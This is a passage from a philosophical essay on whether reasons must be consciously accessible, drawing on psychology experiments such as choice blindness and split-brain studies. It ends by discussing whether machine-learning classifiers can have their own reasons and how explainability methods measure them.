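6. So if responding to a reason required the ability to recognise it as one, Ruth would not know that the folder is grey.

McDowell and Sellars wanted to explain how Ruth's knowledge differs from a thermometer's reading, but if Hofmann is right, their requirement implies that she has no such knowledge. Even if McDowell is right that Ruth can know by looking that she is seeing, her ability to recognise her reason depends on the same unconscious processes that gave her the reason. If those processes fail, her belief and her reflection on it will both go wrong, and she will still be confident in them.

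Hofmann proposes that rationality has two layers. In the first, someone is aware of a fact and competently treats it as a reason. In the second, she also knows that it is a reason, and so can come to know that her belief is justified. He regards this as a further achievement but doesn't think it makes the original belief any better.

Hilary Kornblith, in *On Reflection* (2012), asks why anyone would expect reflection to improve beliefs. The usual answer is that unreflective beliefs may come from unreliable processes, so a responsible person checks them. But reflection is a psychological process too and may itself be unreliable. If every process needs checking, so does reflection, and the checking never ends. If some processes don't need checking, it is not obvious why reflection should be one of them and eyesight shouldn't.

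A check can help even if it is no more reliable than what it checks. Suppose Owen's hunches about whether an applicant will cause trouble are right 80 per cent of the time, and so are his verdicts on reflection. If the errors are independent, both will be right 64 per cent of the time and both wrong 4 per cent of the time. When they agree, they will therefore be right in 64 cases out of 68, or about 94 per cent. But if whatever makes his hunch wrong also makes his reflective verdict wrong, the two will always agree, and Owen will feel surer even though he is still right only 80 per cent of the time.

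Kornblith thinks that real reflection is often closer to the second case. Someone who wants to know whether he was fair to an applicant tends to look for evidence that he was, and usually finds some. How often this happens is a question for psychologists, but it seems clear that reflection improves a belief only when it brings in something the belief didn't already depend on. Ruth found something like that on the second page of the CV, and she couldn't have found it by introspection.

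### Below belief

If Owen doesn't have to be aware of his reason, we can ask how much of what happens in him could be a response to reasons. Matthews (2005), in *Unconscious Reasons*, finds nothing odd in the idea that a reason can be unconscious. For example, a man gives money to a beggar and believes that he is acting on principle, when his real reason is that he wants people to think well of him. Matthews also borrows an argument from Gilbert Ryle. If people had to think through their reasons before doing anything, they would first have to think through their reasons for doing that thinking, and so on without end, so they could never act. This doesn't affect McDowell, who doesn't require people to think before they act, but it does show that most reasons have to operate without anyone attending to them.

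We can also form beliefs in response to several reasons at once without noticing them. Levy discusses an example from Susanna Siegel. You usually eat three slices of pepperoni pizza, but tonight you stop after one and decide the pizza is disgusting. Without realising it, you are responding to the salt, a greasy shine, the fact that someone you dislike loves pepperoni, and arguments you have heard against eating meat. If the shine turned out to be glare from the lights, or the arguments stopped persuading you, your aversion would weaken. Levy thinks this is reasoning and that we can criticise it as such, since the tastes of someone you dislike are a silly reason to reject the pizza and the arguments about meat may not be.

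Boghossian would say that his subject is a different phenomenon. He restricts his account of inference to reasoning that is conscious and voluntary, which he describes as "System 1.5 and up". Psychologists commonly distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Levy objects that we can't stipulate where a natural phenomenon ends, and that the restriction leaves out much of what psychologists study as reasoning.

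Siegel has argued that perceptual experiences can be rational or irrational, although perception looks like a natural place to stop using those terms. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length have arrowheads pointing different ways, and one looks longer even to people who have measured both. It would be odd to call this experience irrational, since no reason changes it. But if you want to win a race so badly that you see your rival cross the line behind you when she was in front, your experience gives you less reason than usual to believe that you won.

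Jenkin considers how perception changes over years, which avoids the dispute about whether desires and beliefs can affect what people see at the moment they see it. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed people a chessboard for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct the position. Masters did much better than novices. People can keep only about seven items in mind at once, so the masters had apparently grouped the pieces into larger units, such as a double attack. Their advantage almost disappears when the pieces are placed at random, so it doesn't come from a better memory in general.

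The masters might see the same things as novices and simply judge or remember them better. Jenkin gives three kinds of evidence that they see something different:

- Masters look at fewer places on the board than novices, and take in more of it at a glance.
- When they look at a chessboard, they show more activity than novices in a brain area that also helps people to recognise faces.
- When they play blindfold, a task that requires mental images interferes with their play, but a verbal task doesn't.

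Taken together, this evidence makes a reasonable case that expertise changes perception. It is not conclusive, because a better memory for chess positions might also change where people look.

Jenkin thinks the change happens in two stages. First, a player repeatedly sees a certain arrangement of pieces while believing that it makes a certain move available, and her visual system gradually acquires a rule that connects the two. Later, when she sees a similar arrangement, her visual system applies the rule and she sees the move. Jenkin compares this with working out the available moves from a rulebook while a friend reads out the positions of the pieces. In both cases, the positions and the rule support the conclusion, so Jenkin argues that the master's experience is based on a reason, and is justified or unjustified depending on that reason.

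This conflicts with the first step of Hofmann's argument, that nobody can have a visual experience for a reason. The disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose that years of prejudice have taught Owen to see a certain kind of face as shifty. If Hofmann is right, the experience itself is neither rational nor irrational, and Owen goes wrong only when he believes it. If Jenkin is right, the experience is already unjustified because it rests on bad reasons, and Owen can't defend himself by saying that he only believed his eyes.

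The weak point in Jenkin's argument is the comparison with the rulebook. It shows that what the visual system starts with supports what it ends with, but not that the system gets there because of that support. Jenkin adds that if someone had taught the player that bishops move sideways, she would see different groups of pieces. That is very likely, but it doesn't show that the support has any effect, because anything that can be trained would turn out differently with different training.

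### The thermostat

A thermostat set to twenty degrees switches the heating on when the room falls to eighteen. The cold is a reason to switch it on, and the thermostat does so because of the cold. It wouldn't have done so in a warm room. A theory on which this is enough for acting on a reason implies that thermostats act on reasons, and most people would take that to refute it.

Being able to describe the thermostat *as if* it had reasons doesn't show that it has them. Levy mentions a village where the tractors climb hills better in reverse, because their reverse gear is stronger. The children say that the tractors are afraid of steep slopes and don't like to see what is coming. This is a good way to predict what a tractor will do on a hill, but nobody thinks that tractors are afraid. A defender of the view needs some difference between Owen and the thermostat that doesn't depend on reflection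 or language.

One proposal, from Jenkin, is that a mechanism responds to reasons only if it is flexible, meaning that new reasons can change *how* it responds. For example, a baker plans a rhubarb pie for her cousin, discovers that he has only been pretending to like rhubarb, and makes a blueberry pie instead. An ordinary thermostat can't do anything similar. But some thermostats learn when people are usually at home and adjust the heating accordingly, and it would be surprising if that gave them reasons.

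Jenkin therefore adds two further conditions. The mechanism must respond to states that can be true or false, such as beliefs and experiences, and it must respond to the support that they provide. The first condition excludes the optic nerve, which responds only to the effect of light on the retina. The second excludes mere association, as when someone who always eats a doughnut on the ferry comes to think of doughnuts whenever she thinks of ferries. These conditions seem right, but we can't apply them to the learning thermostat until we know whether its record of when people come home is a belief, which is close to what we were trying to find out.

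Another proposal is that a reason must be integrated with the agent's other states. Owen's feeling about the applicant can combine with his other desires and beliefs. If he were desperate to fill the post, he might interview her anyway, and if his boss asked him for someone who stands up to authority, he might put her at the top of the list. This is Hurley's holism, and she points out that even a thermostat has a little of it, since it needs different outputs to reach the same temperature on different days. We also cannot demand that an agent's states be completely integrated. Jenkin describes a scholar who defends feminism in his academic work and treats women as inferiors everywhere else. Both sets of beliefs are his, even though neither influences the other.

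Hurley answers the thermostat objection by arguing that a thermostat can't make mistakes. Suppose it keeps the room at eighteen degrees. We can say that it is aiming at twenty and failing, or aiming at eighteen and succeeding, and nothing in its dispositions makes one of these descriptions correct. This is Kripke's problem about "plus" and "quus". Hurley thinks an animal can be mistaken because it is more complex than a thermostat and because its evolutionary history gives its behaviour a function. She admits she has no conclusive argument for this, but she doesn't see how having concepts or language would solve the problem any better.

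But a thermostat has a function too. Its manufacturer made it to keep rooms at the temperature on the dial, and it is faulty if it keeps them two degrees colder. One might reply that this purpose belongs to the manufacturer rather than to the thermostat. Matthews says that people and other animals act for reasons because they have purposes, and contrasts them with machines. But animals didn't choose the functions that evolution gave them, so it isn't clear why those functions should belong to the animals any more than the thermostat's function belongs to the thermostat.

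Some creatures can also correct their mistakes, which seems more important. Levy describes a New Caledonian crow called Betty, who tried to lift a small basket of food out of a tube with a straight piece of wire. When that failed, she used a crack in a nearby tray to bend the wire into a hook, then lifted out the basket. Later research found that wild crows of this species routinely bend twigs, so Betty may have been less inventive than she seemed. But she did treat her first attempt as a failure and changed her means while keeping her goal, whereas a faulty thermostat keeps making the room too cold until somebody repairs it.

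A fourth proposal is that the response must belong to the whole agent, not just a part. This helps explain why Owen's pupils don't have a reason to contract in bright light. Jenkin argues that a chess master's perceptual learning passes this test because it begins with her own experiences and beliefs and ends with another of her experiences. But digestion begins when she eats a sandwich and ends when she feels full, and she doesn't digest the sandwich for a reason. Jenkin also says that we give the master credit for her expertise. But we give a weightlifter credit for the muscles he trained to build, and we don't think they respond to reasons. The test alone can't exclude the thermostat either, because the whole thermostat switches on the heating, and our doubt is about whether it is an agent.

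No single proposal separates Owen from the thermostat, but the proposals work better together. There is a strong case that a creature acts for reasons if what moves it can combine with its other aims and information, if it changes its behaviour when that behaviour stops serving its aims, and if these changes affect what it does in general and not just one reflex. The rat at the lever meets all three conditions to some extent, while the thermostat hardly meets any of them. None of the conditions requires a biological body, so they don't rule out machines in general.

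They don't draw a sharp line either. Keil, commenting on Glock's work, observes that most or even all mental abilities come in degrees, and that writers on animal minds constantly add phrases like "at least rudimentary". Sterelny, in *Charting control-space*, agrees with Hurley that much lies between a reflex and a fully intentional agent, but doubts that everyday psychological concepts such as intention are the right ones for describing it. If he is right, there may be no answer to whether the learning thermostat has a very slight reason for warming the house at six. We could still say exactly what it responds to, what it would do if people's habits changed, and which of its errors it could correct.

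## How well people know the reasons they act on

Owen admits that he can't say what moved him. Ruth says at once that it was the gap in the CV, and most people would believe her. If psychologists could show that people in Ruth's position are often wrong, that would be a problem for the view that reasons must be conscious. On the strict version of this view, Ruth has no reason whenever she doesn't know what she is acting on, and a language model that can't identify what produced its output is no worse off than she is. On the lenient version, we need to know both what people say when asked and what they could discover if they tried.

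### Stockings and detergent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone said no. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

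In another study, 81 male students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". Later, the researchers asked them to name a detergent, expecting the pair to make them think of Tide. Across eight such pairs, memorising the pair doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as reasons for their answers, saying instead that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

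These answers weren't necessarily wrong. If the frequency rose from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it anyway. Even a student influenced by the words might not have thought of Tide if his mother had used another brand. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their participants may often have been right to say that some other influence mattered more.

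Their study of a college teacher is harder to explain in this way. Students watched an interview in which he was either friendly or cold. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the cold version found them irritating, while most who saw the friendly one found them attractive. The first group denied that their dislike of the man had affected these ratings. They thought they disliked him because his accent was irritating, when apparently they found his accent irritating because they disliked him.

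People also reported influences that didn't exist. The researchers gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who read the description only afterwards predicted that it would have added to the effect.

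Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements much as an outsider would, by asking what would plausibly have caused them, rather than by observing how they reached them. A messy crib seems likely to make a sad story sadder, while a stocking's position on a table doesn't seem like a reason to prefer it. On this theory, people are often right about why they did something, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

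The studies don't establish so much. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of the effects were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also admit that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. John Adair and Barry Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), argued that the data don't hold up when analysed for "demand characteristics", the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what the experimenter expects of them. They also thought Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective.

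A more recent criticism, made in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), is that researchers have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and introspection with reasoning or looking back. A shopper might be well aware of comparing the weave of two stockings but have no way of observing that the stockings' positions biased the comparison.

### Choosing a home

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues tested people's knowledge of more ordinary decisions in five studies with 1,144 participants. In the studies of homes, each participant made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent that differed in nine respects, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they thought they had given to each respect. The researchers compared these reports with the weights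 that best explained the choices.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had considered only one feature, which made an accurate report easy, but excluding them lowered the averages only slightly. People were less accurate about their *method*, such as whether they had used the shortcut of ignoring all but the most important feature, but they still did better than chance.

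The researchers also showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for guessing the weights correctly. These observers were less accurate than the participants. This is good evidence against the theory that we know our own reasons only as a well-informed outsider could.

Morris and colleagues found that most people in their studies used shortcuts, and they criticise the studies of the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone weighs every feature. But their results don't show that the shoppers knew why they preferred the stockings on the right. Morris and colleagues listed the features that might matter and asked about each one, and their participants had just made 100 similar choices. Ruth may know quite accurately how much weight she gives to management experience and still be unaware that she gives it more weight late in the afternoon.

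### The swapped photograph

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 trials he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 70 per cent were still undetected after the experiment. The researchers called this failure to notice the swaps *choice blindness*.

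Some people justified their choice by citing something true only of the face they had rejected, which can't have been why they chose the other one. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* describes comparisons that found no significant difference between explanations of real and swapped choices in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. So someone's confidence in explaining a choice doesn't show that she knows her reason for it.

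Other researchers have found choice blindness many times, including with moral decisions and consumer products, so the basic result is solid. Its meaning is less clear, because the faces were often similar and nothing depended on the choice. A participant who has no reason to suspect a trick may also sensibly trust the photograph in her hand over her memory of a moment ago.

Some participants may have been too polite to mention the swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computer experiments with 64 people in all. In the first, they swapped the picture in eight of 30 trials and gave participants five seconds to look at it before explaining their choice. They also measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised, and asked afterwards which swaps they had noticed. Participants often said they had noticed a swap but had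 not mentioned it, and their pupils widened when the picture was wrong whether or not they had reported it.

Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps and keep quiet, which seems too strong. Someone who has just learned about the swaps may exaggerate how much she suspected, and a widening pupil shows that her brain registered something unexpected, not that she was aware of it. But any participants who did know they were looking at the wrong picture were playing along when they explained their choice, so their explanations are not evidence of whether they knew their own reasons. People therefore probably missed fewer than the 87 per cent of swaps originally reported as undetected.

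### The snow scene and the shovel

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, a picture flashed on one side of the visual field reaches only the opposite half, and in most people only the left half can speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snow scene to the right half, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel.

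When they asked him why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of his brain had no information about the snow. P.S. seems to have seen what his left hand was doing and come up with an explanation, without any sense that he was guessing. Gazzaniga believes that everyone's left hemisphere constantly interprets their behaviour this way.

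The case shows that someone can give a fluent, sincere and false explanation of his own action. We can't tell from it how often people with intact brains do this, because the operation had cut the connection that would normally have let P.S. know about the snow. Few patients have had this operation, and even fewer have taken part in such experiments.

It is also unclear whose reason the snow was. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, thinks such patients do not act for reasons in these experiments, so their explanations can't teach us about actions that people do perform for reasons. But a shovel is a good match for snow, and something in P.S. evidently responded to that. If we attribute this response to him, he had a reason and was wrong about what it was, whereas if we attribute it only to half of his brain, he had no reason and invented one.

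### Influences and reasons

Sandis replies more generally that Nisbett and Wilson asked people for their reasons but judged the answers as though they had asked about influences. Suppose the position of the stockings made the pair on the right seem smoother. A shopper who says "I chose these because they're smoother" is wrong about the stockings but right about her motivating reason. The position of the stockings is only an explanatory reason for her choice. Othello was similarly wrong about Desdemona but right about why he killed her.

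Sandis's example of Frank is closer to Ruth's work. Frank gives a job to Arno rather than Maureen because he thinks Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, but Frank believes otherwise because of a bias against women that he doesn't know he has. According to Sandis, Frank knows his reason. His bias explains why he had that reason, and it would be a mistake to call the bias his "real" reason. The distinction could matter in court, for instance in deciding whether someone committed a hate crime.

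This reply works only if the stated reason made a difference to the choice. Sandis accepts that if fancy packaging would make people buy a product whatever they believed about its contents, their belief that it was good would play no part in the choice. He thinks the evidence shows that packaging and position affect choices by changing people's beliefs. But Nisbett and Wilson recorded only what the shoppers chose and what they said afterwards. We can't use their data to distinguish a shopper who chose the right-hand pair because it seemed smoother from one who picked it first and thought of smoothness only when someone asked.

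We could test Frank by showing him Maureen's typing scores. If he changes his mind, typing speed was probably his reason. But he might instead decide that the job really needs Arno's experience with spreadsheets. In a 2005 study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people assessing candidates for a traditionally male job similarly tended to decide that it required whatever qualifications the man had. If Frank would have found a reason to hire Arno whatever the scores were, it is hard to believe that typing speed decided the matter, even though he was thinking about it at the time.

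Sandis shows that someone can know her reason without knowing the influences on her choice, and that the experiments don't prove that people are usually wrong about their reasons. The experiments don't prove that people are usually right either, and Sandis accepts that people sometimes invent reasons. When the psychologist Jonathan Haidt interviewed people about harmless violations of taboos, such as incest with no bad consequences, they offered one reason after another, gave up each one under questioning, and didn't change their minds. Sandis concludes that they held their view for no reason.

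### Looking at the sky

*Knowing Our Reasons* (Keeling 2018) defends the idea that people know their own reasons in a way that nobody else can. In Keeling's example, she tells a friend in a supermarket that the weekend will be sunny. The friend asks why she believes this, and she says the clouds look fine. Her friend would have to study her behaviour to learn her reason, but she can consider what supports expecting sunshine and take whatever she finds as her reason for expecting it. Philosophers call this a *transparency method*, because she looks through her belief to the weather.

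The method works well if people believe things because of what they think supports them. But suppose Ruth rejected an applicant because of the applicant's surname. If she now considers what supports the rejection, she will find the gap in the CV and report it as her reason. So the method fails in just the cases where someone's real reason is one she wouldn't defend. Keeling can reply that a method may give us knowledge even if it sometimes fails, as eyesight does. That is fair, but we can often tell when conditions are bad for seeing, while an invented reason seems just like a real one to the person who gives it.

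Keeling also holds that someone with a motivating reason must be in a position to know that she has it. This would make the requirement of access true of everyone, and no experiment could show that people have reasons they can't know about, because whatever a participant couldn't have known would not have been her reason. If Owen is in no position to find out that the applicant's boast moved him, it would also follow that the boast wasn't his reason for rejecting her, even though his response to it depended on what made it a reason. Someone who finds the cases of Owen and Huckleberry Finn convincing will therefore want to reject this part of Keeling's view.

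### Reasons for other people

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others. This would explain why people give reasons so readily, even if they are often a poor source of information about why they acted. On their view, Ruth typically reaches a verdict by intuition, and looks for reasons because she expects to have to defend it to Helen. She will tend to look only for reasons that support her side and to accept weak ones, but she will be much more critical of Helen's reasons.

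Mercier tested this in 2016 with Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson and Hall by adapting the choice-blindness experiment. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote down arguments for their answers. The researchers then showed them one of their own arguments as if somebody else had written it. More than half of those who didn't notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject a bad one.

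This supports the claim that people judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own, but it doesn't follow that the reasons they give are false. A lawyer also chooses arguments to persuade, and many of them are true. If Ruth's explanations never helped Helen predict what Ruth would do next, Helen would soon stop listening. People who want to be believed therefore have some incentive to be accurate.

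### What people could find out

Most of these experiments record what people say without preparation, often after the event. They show that people regularly fail to mention things that influenced them, and sometimes sincerely give reasons that can't have been theirs. They don't show that people couldn't do better, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. To show that people could never be accurate, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to interrupt participants in the middle of a decision, tell them to attend to their thoughts, and coach them in how to do it.

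In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment with the faces, but after some choices an interviewer helped the participant recall in detail how she had made it. Participants then detected 80 per cent of the swaps, far more than they did without this help. This suggests that many people have access to their decisions that they don't ordinarily use. But going over a choice in detail also makes it easier to remember the face, and someone can know which face she chose without knowing why.

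Other influences seem impossible to discover by looking inward. A shopper could not work out by reflection that the right-hand pair had an advantage, since the researchers found this out by counting choices. She could learn it from them, just as Owen could learn from his colleague's study of the files that boasts put him off. If that counts as access, people could in principle have access to almost any influence on them, but so could a machine whose developers told it the results of their tests. If it doesn't count, some influences on people are permanently closed to reflection. People might still have reflective access to their reasons if Sandis is right that such influences are not reasons.

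### Equally opaque?

Several philosophers have used the psychological evidence to defend machines. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the *equal opacity argument*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. We can't fully trace how a complex AI system reaches its decisions, and the explanations it offers are simplified reconstructions.
2. Experiments show that people can't fully trace their own decisions either, and that they too explain them with reconstructions.
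3. We nevertheless accept people's explanations as good enough.
4. So it would be a double standard to demand more of machines.

John Zerilli and his colleagues defended a version of this argument in 2019, and Cameron Buckner has cited choice blindness in support of another. Peters points out that Zerilli and his colleagues move from the claim that people are frequently mistaken about their motives to the much stronger conclusion that human decisions are no more transparent than those of machines. Morris and colleagues later found that people knew a good deal about some of their decisions, which makes this step harder to defend. But the argument succeeds against a strict requirement of access, since Ruth will sometimes fail to meet it too.

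Peters's main reply is that people's explanations change what they do next. Ruth knows that Helen can hold her to any reason she gives, as with Tom's promotion, so she tries to act in line with it. Even if her explanation was false when she gave it, it becomes a better guide to her later decisions.

Choice blindness experiments provide some evidence that explaining a choice may shape people's later choices and opinions, even when they never made the choice they are explaining. In follow-up experiments, people who had explained why they "chose" a face they had actually rejected chose that face when they saw the pair again. In a study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people defended political opinions opposite to those they had just expressed. A week later, many still held the new opinions, especially those who had given reasons for them.

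Peters contrasts this with AI systems in which one program makes the decision and a second program explains it. Suppose the first program relies on ethnicity to predict which prisoners will reoffend. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, so the second program wrongly reports that the first relied on age. The report has no effect on the first program, which will keep using ethnicity until a programmer notices. A judge who made the same false report about her own decision would be under pressure to start relying on age.

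This difference is real, but it doesn't help the prisoner whose case the judge has already decided. Peters accepts that self-regulation can't change the cause of a past decision. It doesn't guarantee a good reason either, since Strandberg's participants were living up to opinions an experimenter had planted. Peters also argues that people must generally keep to their stated reasons, because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. That isn't strong evidence, because Helen would have to compare her notes on dozens of applicants to notice that Ruth was inconsistent, and few managers do that.

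The contrast is also less sharp for a language model that writes both the decision and the explanation. Once the model has written "no management experience", those words may well make its later answers in that conversation more consistent with them. Researchers now directly test the separate question of whether such words report what produced the decision. Any such consistency normally ends with the conversation, whereas Ruth carries what she has told Helen over to the next CV.

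## Whether a machine's output can be explained by the machine's own reasons

A machine can report its reasons accurately only if it has reasons. Suppose a hospital uses an image classifier, a program that has learned from thousands of labelled photographs to sort moles into malignant and benign. It labels a patient's mole malignant but reports no reasons. A technician then edits the photograph to smooth the mole's irregular border, changes nothing else, and runs the program again. This time it labels the mole benign.

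The irregular border is therefore an explanatory reason for the first label. It is also a normative reason, because malignant moles often have irregular borders. But it could be both without being the classifier's own reason, just as a cold room can explain and justify a thermostat's switching on the heating without being the thermostat's own reason. When a dermatologist says "because of its irregular border", she gives her motivating reason. The dispute is about whether the irregular border could ever be the classifier's motivating reason.

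### Reasons without awareness

John Zerilli, who has also defended machines by pointing to people's ignorance of their own motives, thinks that a machine's own reasons could explain its output. He relies on what Dennett called the *intentional stance*. To take this stance towards something, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. If we credit the classifier with the aim of labelling moles correctly and with the information in the photograph, we will predict that it labels a mole with a ragged border malignant, which it usually does.

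*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses the view that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and attributing them is the best way to explain it. The classifier would struggle to meet this condition. It does only one thing, so a plain description of the features it responds to predicts its behaviour at least as well as an account of what it wants. The plain description may even do better. Suppose doctors had laid a ruler beside most of the malignant moles in the training photographs, and the classifier learned to respond to rulers. From the intentional stance, we would wrongly expect it to label a harmless mole beside a ruler benign.

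Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose a "functional picture" of motivating reasons. A motivating reason is normally something that counts in favour of an action in the agent's eyes. They keep the phrase "in the agent's eyes" but don't take it to imply awareness. For them, a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output. They also say a system reasons, in a deflationary sense, if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain premises.

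A good explanation of this kind has to specify what role each piece of information played. In their example, a hiring system recommends against an applicant called April, whose mother bribed Yale to admit her. Someone tells Herbert, the human resources manager, that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe. This could mean either that the bribe cancelled her Yale degree as a reason to hire her, or that the bribe was a reason not to hire her because it suggested a lack of integrity. Herbert agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he has low moral character and thinks that a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. So he needs to know which role the bribe played before he can tell whether he disagrees with the system.

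The technician's test of the mole leaves the same question open. The classifier may treat an irregular border as evidence of malignancy, or it may treat small size as evidence that a mole is benign, except when the border is irregular.

Baum and colleagues admit that it may be hard to find out whether a machine's own reasons explain its output. The system may have no decision process in the relevant sense, much as someone can ride a bicycle without reasoning about balance. If there is a process, it may be spread over so many artificial neurons that nobody can access it, or it may be too complicated for people to understand. They propose building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar inputs, and to which we can properly attribute reasons. A technique called LIME already approximates complicated programs in this way. The simpler model can reveal a fault, such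 as an image program labelling a picture "wolf" because there was snow in it.

This is useful, but the reasons we find this way belong to the simpler system. Two systems can agree about a range of photographs and still work differently. A doctor who looks at borders and one who looks at rulers might agree about every mole in a hospital's files. Baum and colleagues say that where the original system has no reasoning process, we can still generate good enough explanations by interpreting its behaviour from outside. They also say that a reason explanation must cite the information that actually contributed to the output, and an interpretation that merely fits the behaviour may not cite it.

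Three of them have since made a more ambitious claim. In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by the system's own practical reasons and reasoning, and they answer four objections. Their premise is that people use these systems because the systems serve them so well. One could get from this premise to their conclusion by arguing that the classifier is right too often for luck, so its labels must depend on features that make them correct, and that to depend on such features is to respond to reasons. The last step is the doubtful one, because it implies that thermostats respond to reasons too, since they also serve us well because what they do depends on what makes it sensible.

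Schmidt may not mean that a classifier has reasons in quite the sense that Ruth does. In *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen, 2025), an interview with Barbara Steffen, she says that existing systems only simulate mental abilities such as understanding language. If reasoning is a genuine mental ability, it is hard to see how such systems could literally reason. She also says that they plausibly lack what the philosopher Helen Steward calls two-way powers. Someone at an open fridge can reach for the apple juice or not, whereas a fragile glass simply breaks when struck. The lack of two-way powers matters less for the classifier, because labelling a mole is more like forming a belief than reaching for juice. People can't usually choose whether to believe what they see, but they may still have reasons for believing it.

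### Measuring what a neuron supports

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, try to find reasons inside the network. Each unit, or neuron, in an artificial network takes a numerical value, its activation, for each input. They run the network on a set of sample cases and list a neuron's activation in each, which gives the neuron's *reasons vector*. They then calculate how strongly the vector supports any statement that is true in some of the cases and false in the others.

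The calculation has three steps:

1. Give each case a starting probability.
2. Multiply each probability by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the neuron's activation in that case, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Compare the odds of the statement before and after:

strength of support = ½ × log(new odds ÷ old odds)

The odds of a statement are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose we have four photographs of moles, each with a starting probability of ¼, and a neuron with these activations:

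| Photograph | Activation | e to that power |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular border, malignant | 2 | 7.39 |
| Irregular border, benign | 1 | 2.72 |
| Smooth border, malignant | 0 | 1.00 |
| Smooth border, benign | −1 | 0.37 |

The old odds of "the border is irregular" are 1. The new odds are (7.39 + 2.72) ÷ (1.00 + 0.37), or about 7.39, and half the logarithm of that gives a strength of 1. For "the mole is malignant", the new odds are (7.39 + 1.00) ÷ (2.72 + 0.37), or about 2.72, so the strength is ½. The neuron therefore supports both statements, but the one about the border more strongly. Its strength for "the mole is benign" is −½, so it counts against that statement. Hornischer and Leitgeb interpret a group of neurons by adding up the neurons' vectors.

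They tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy. They took an image of a digit, found the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. This always changed the network's answer for every digit except 1. That isn't very strong evidence, because a big enough disturbance might produce one of the nine wrong answers anyway. Making the network give a particular wrong answer is harder. They tried this by reversing the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the digit they wanted, and it worked about 60 per cent of the time for seven of the ten digits.

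They also trained a network to make each output neuron support its own digit more strongly. On ordinary images, the network was no more accurate than one trained in the usual way, but it was harder to fool with images altered to cause mistakes. At the highest level of interference they report, it got 44.6 per cent right and the ordinary network 27.1 per cent. Finally, they used the method on a small language model that was classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. By changing ten numbers in its last layer, they reversed 97.9 per cent of its correct "positive" verdicts and 98.6 per cent of its correct "negative" ones. But the last layer comes immediately before the program calculates the probability of each word, so the result shows that these numbers help produce the verdict but reveals much less about how the model arrived at it.

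The method could help someone discover that a classifier responds to rulers, but it can't show that the border is the classifier's *reason*. We could do the same calculation with a thermometer in four rooms, and its readings would support "this room is warm". The researcher, not the network, chooses the cases, the statements and the starting probabilities. The interventions also show that a neuron influences the output, but so does the thermometer inside a thermostat. So Hornischer and Leitgeb measure what a state of the network is evidence for and whether it affects the output, but not whether the network treats it as evidence.

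### A dilemma about black boxes

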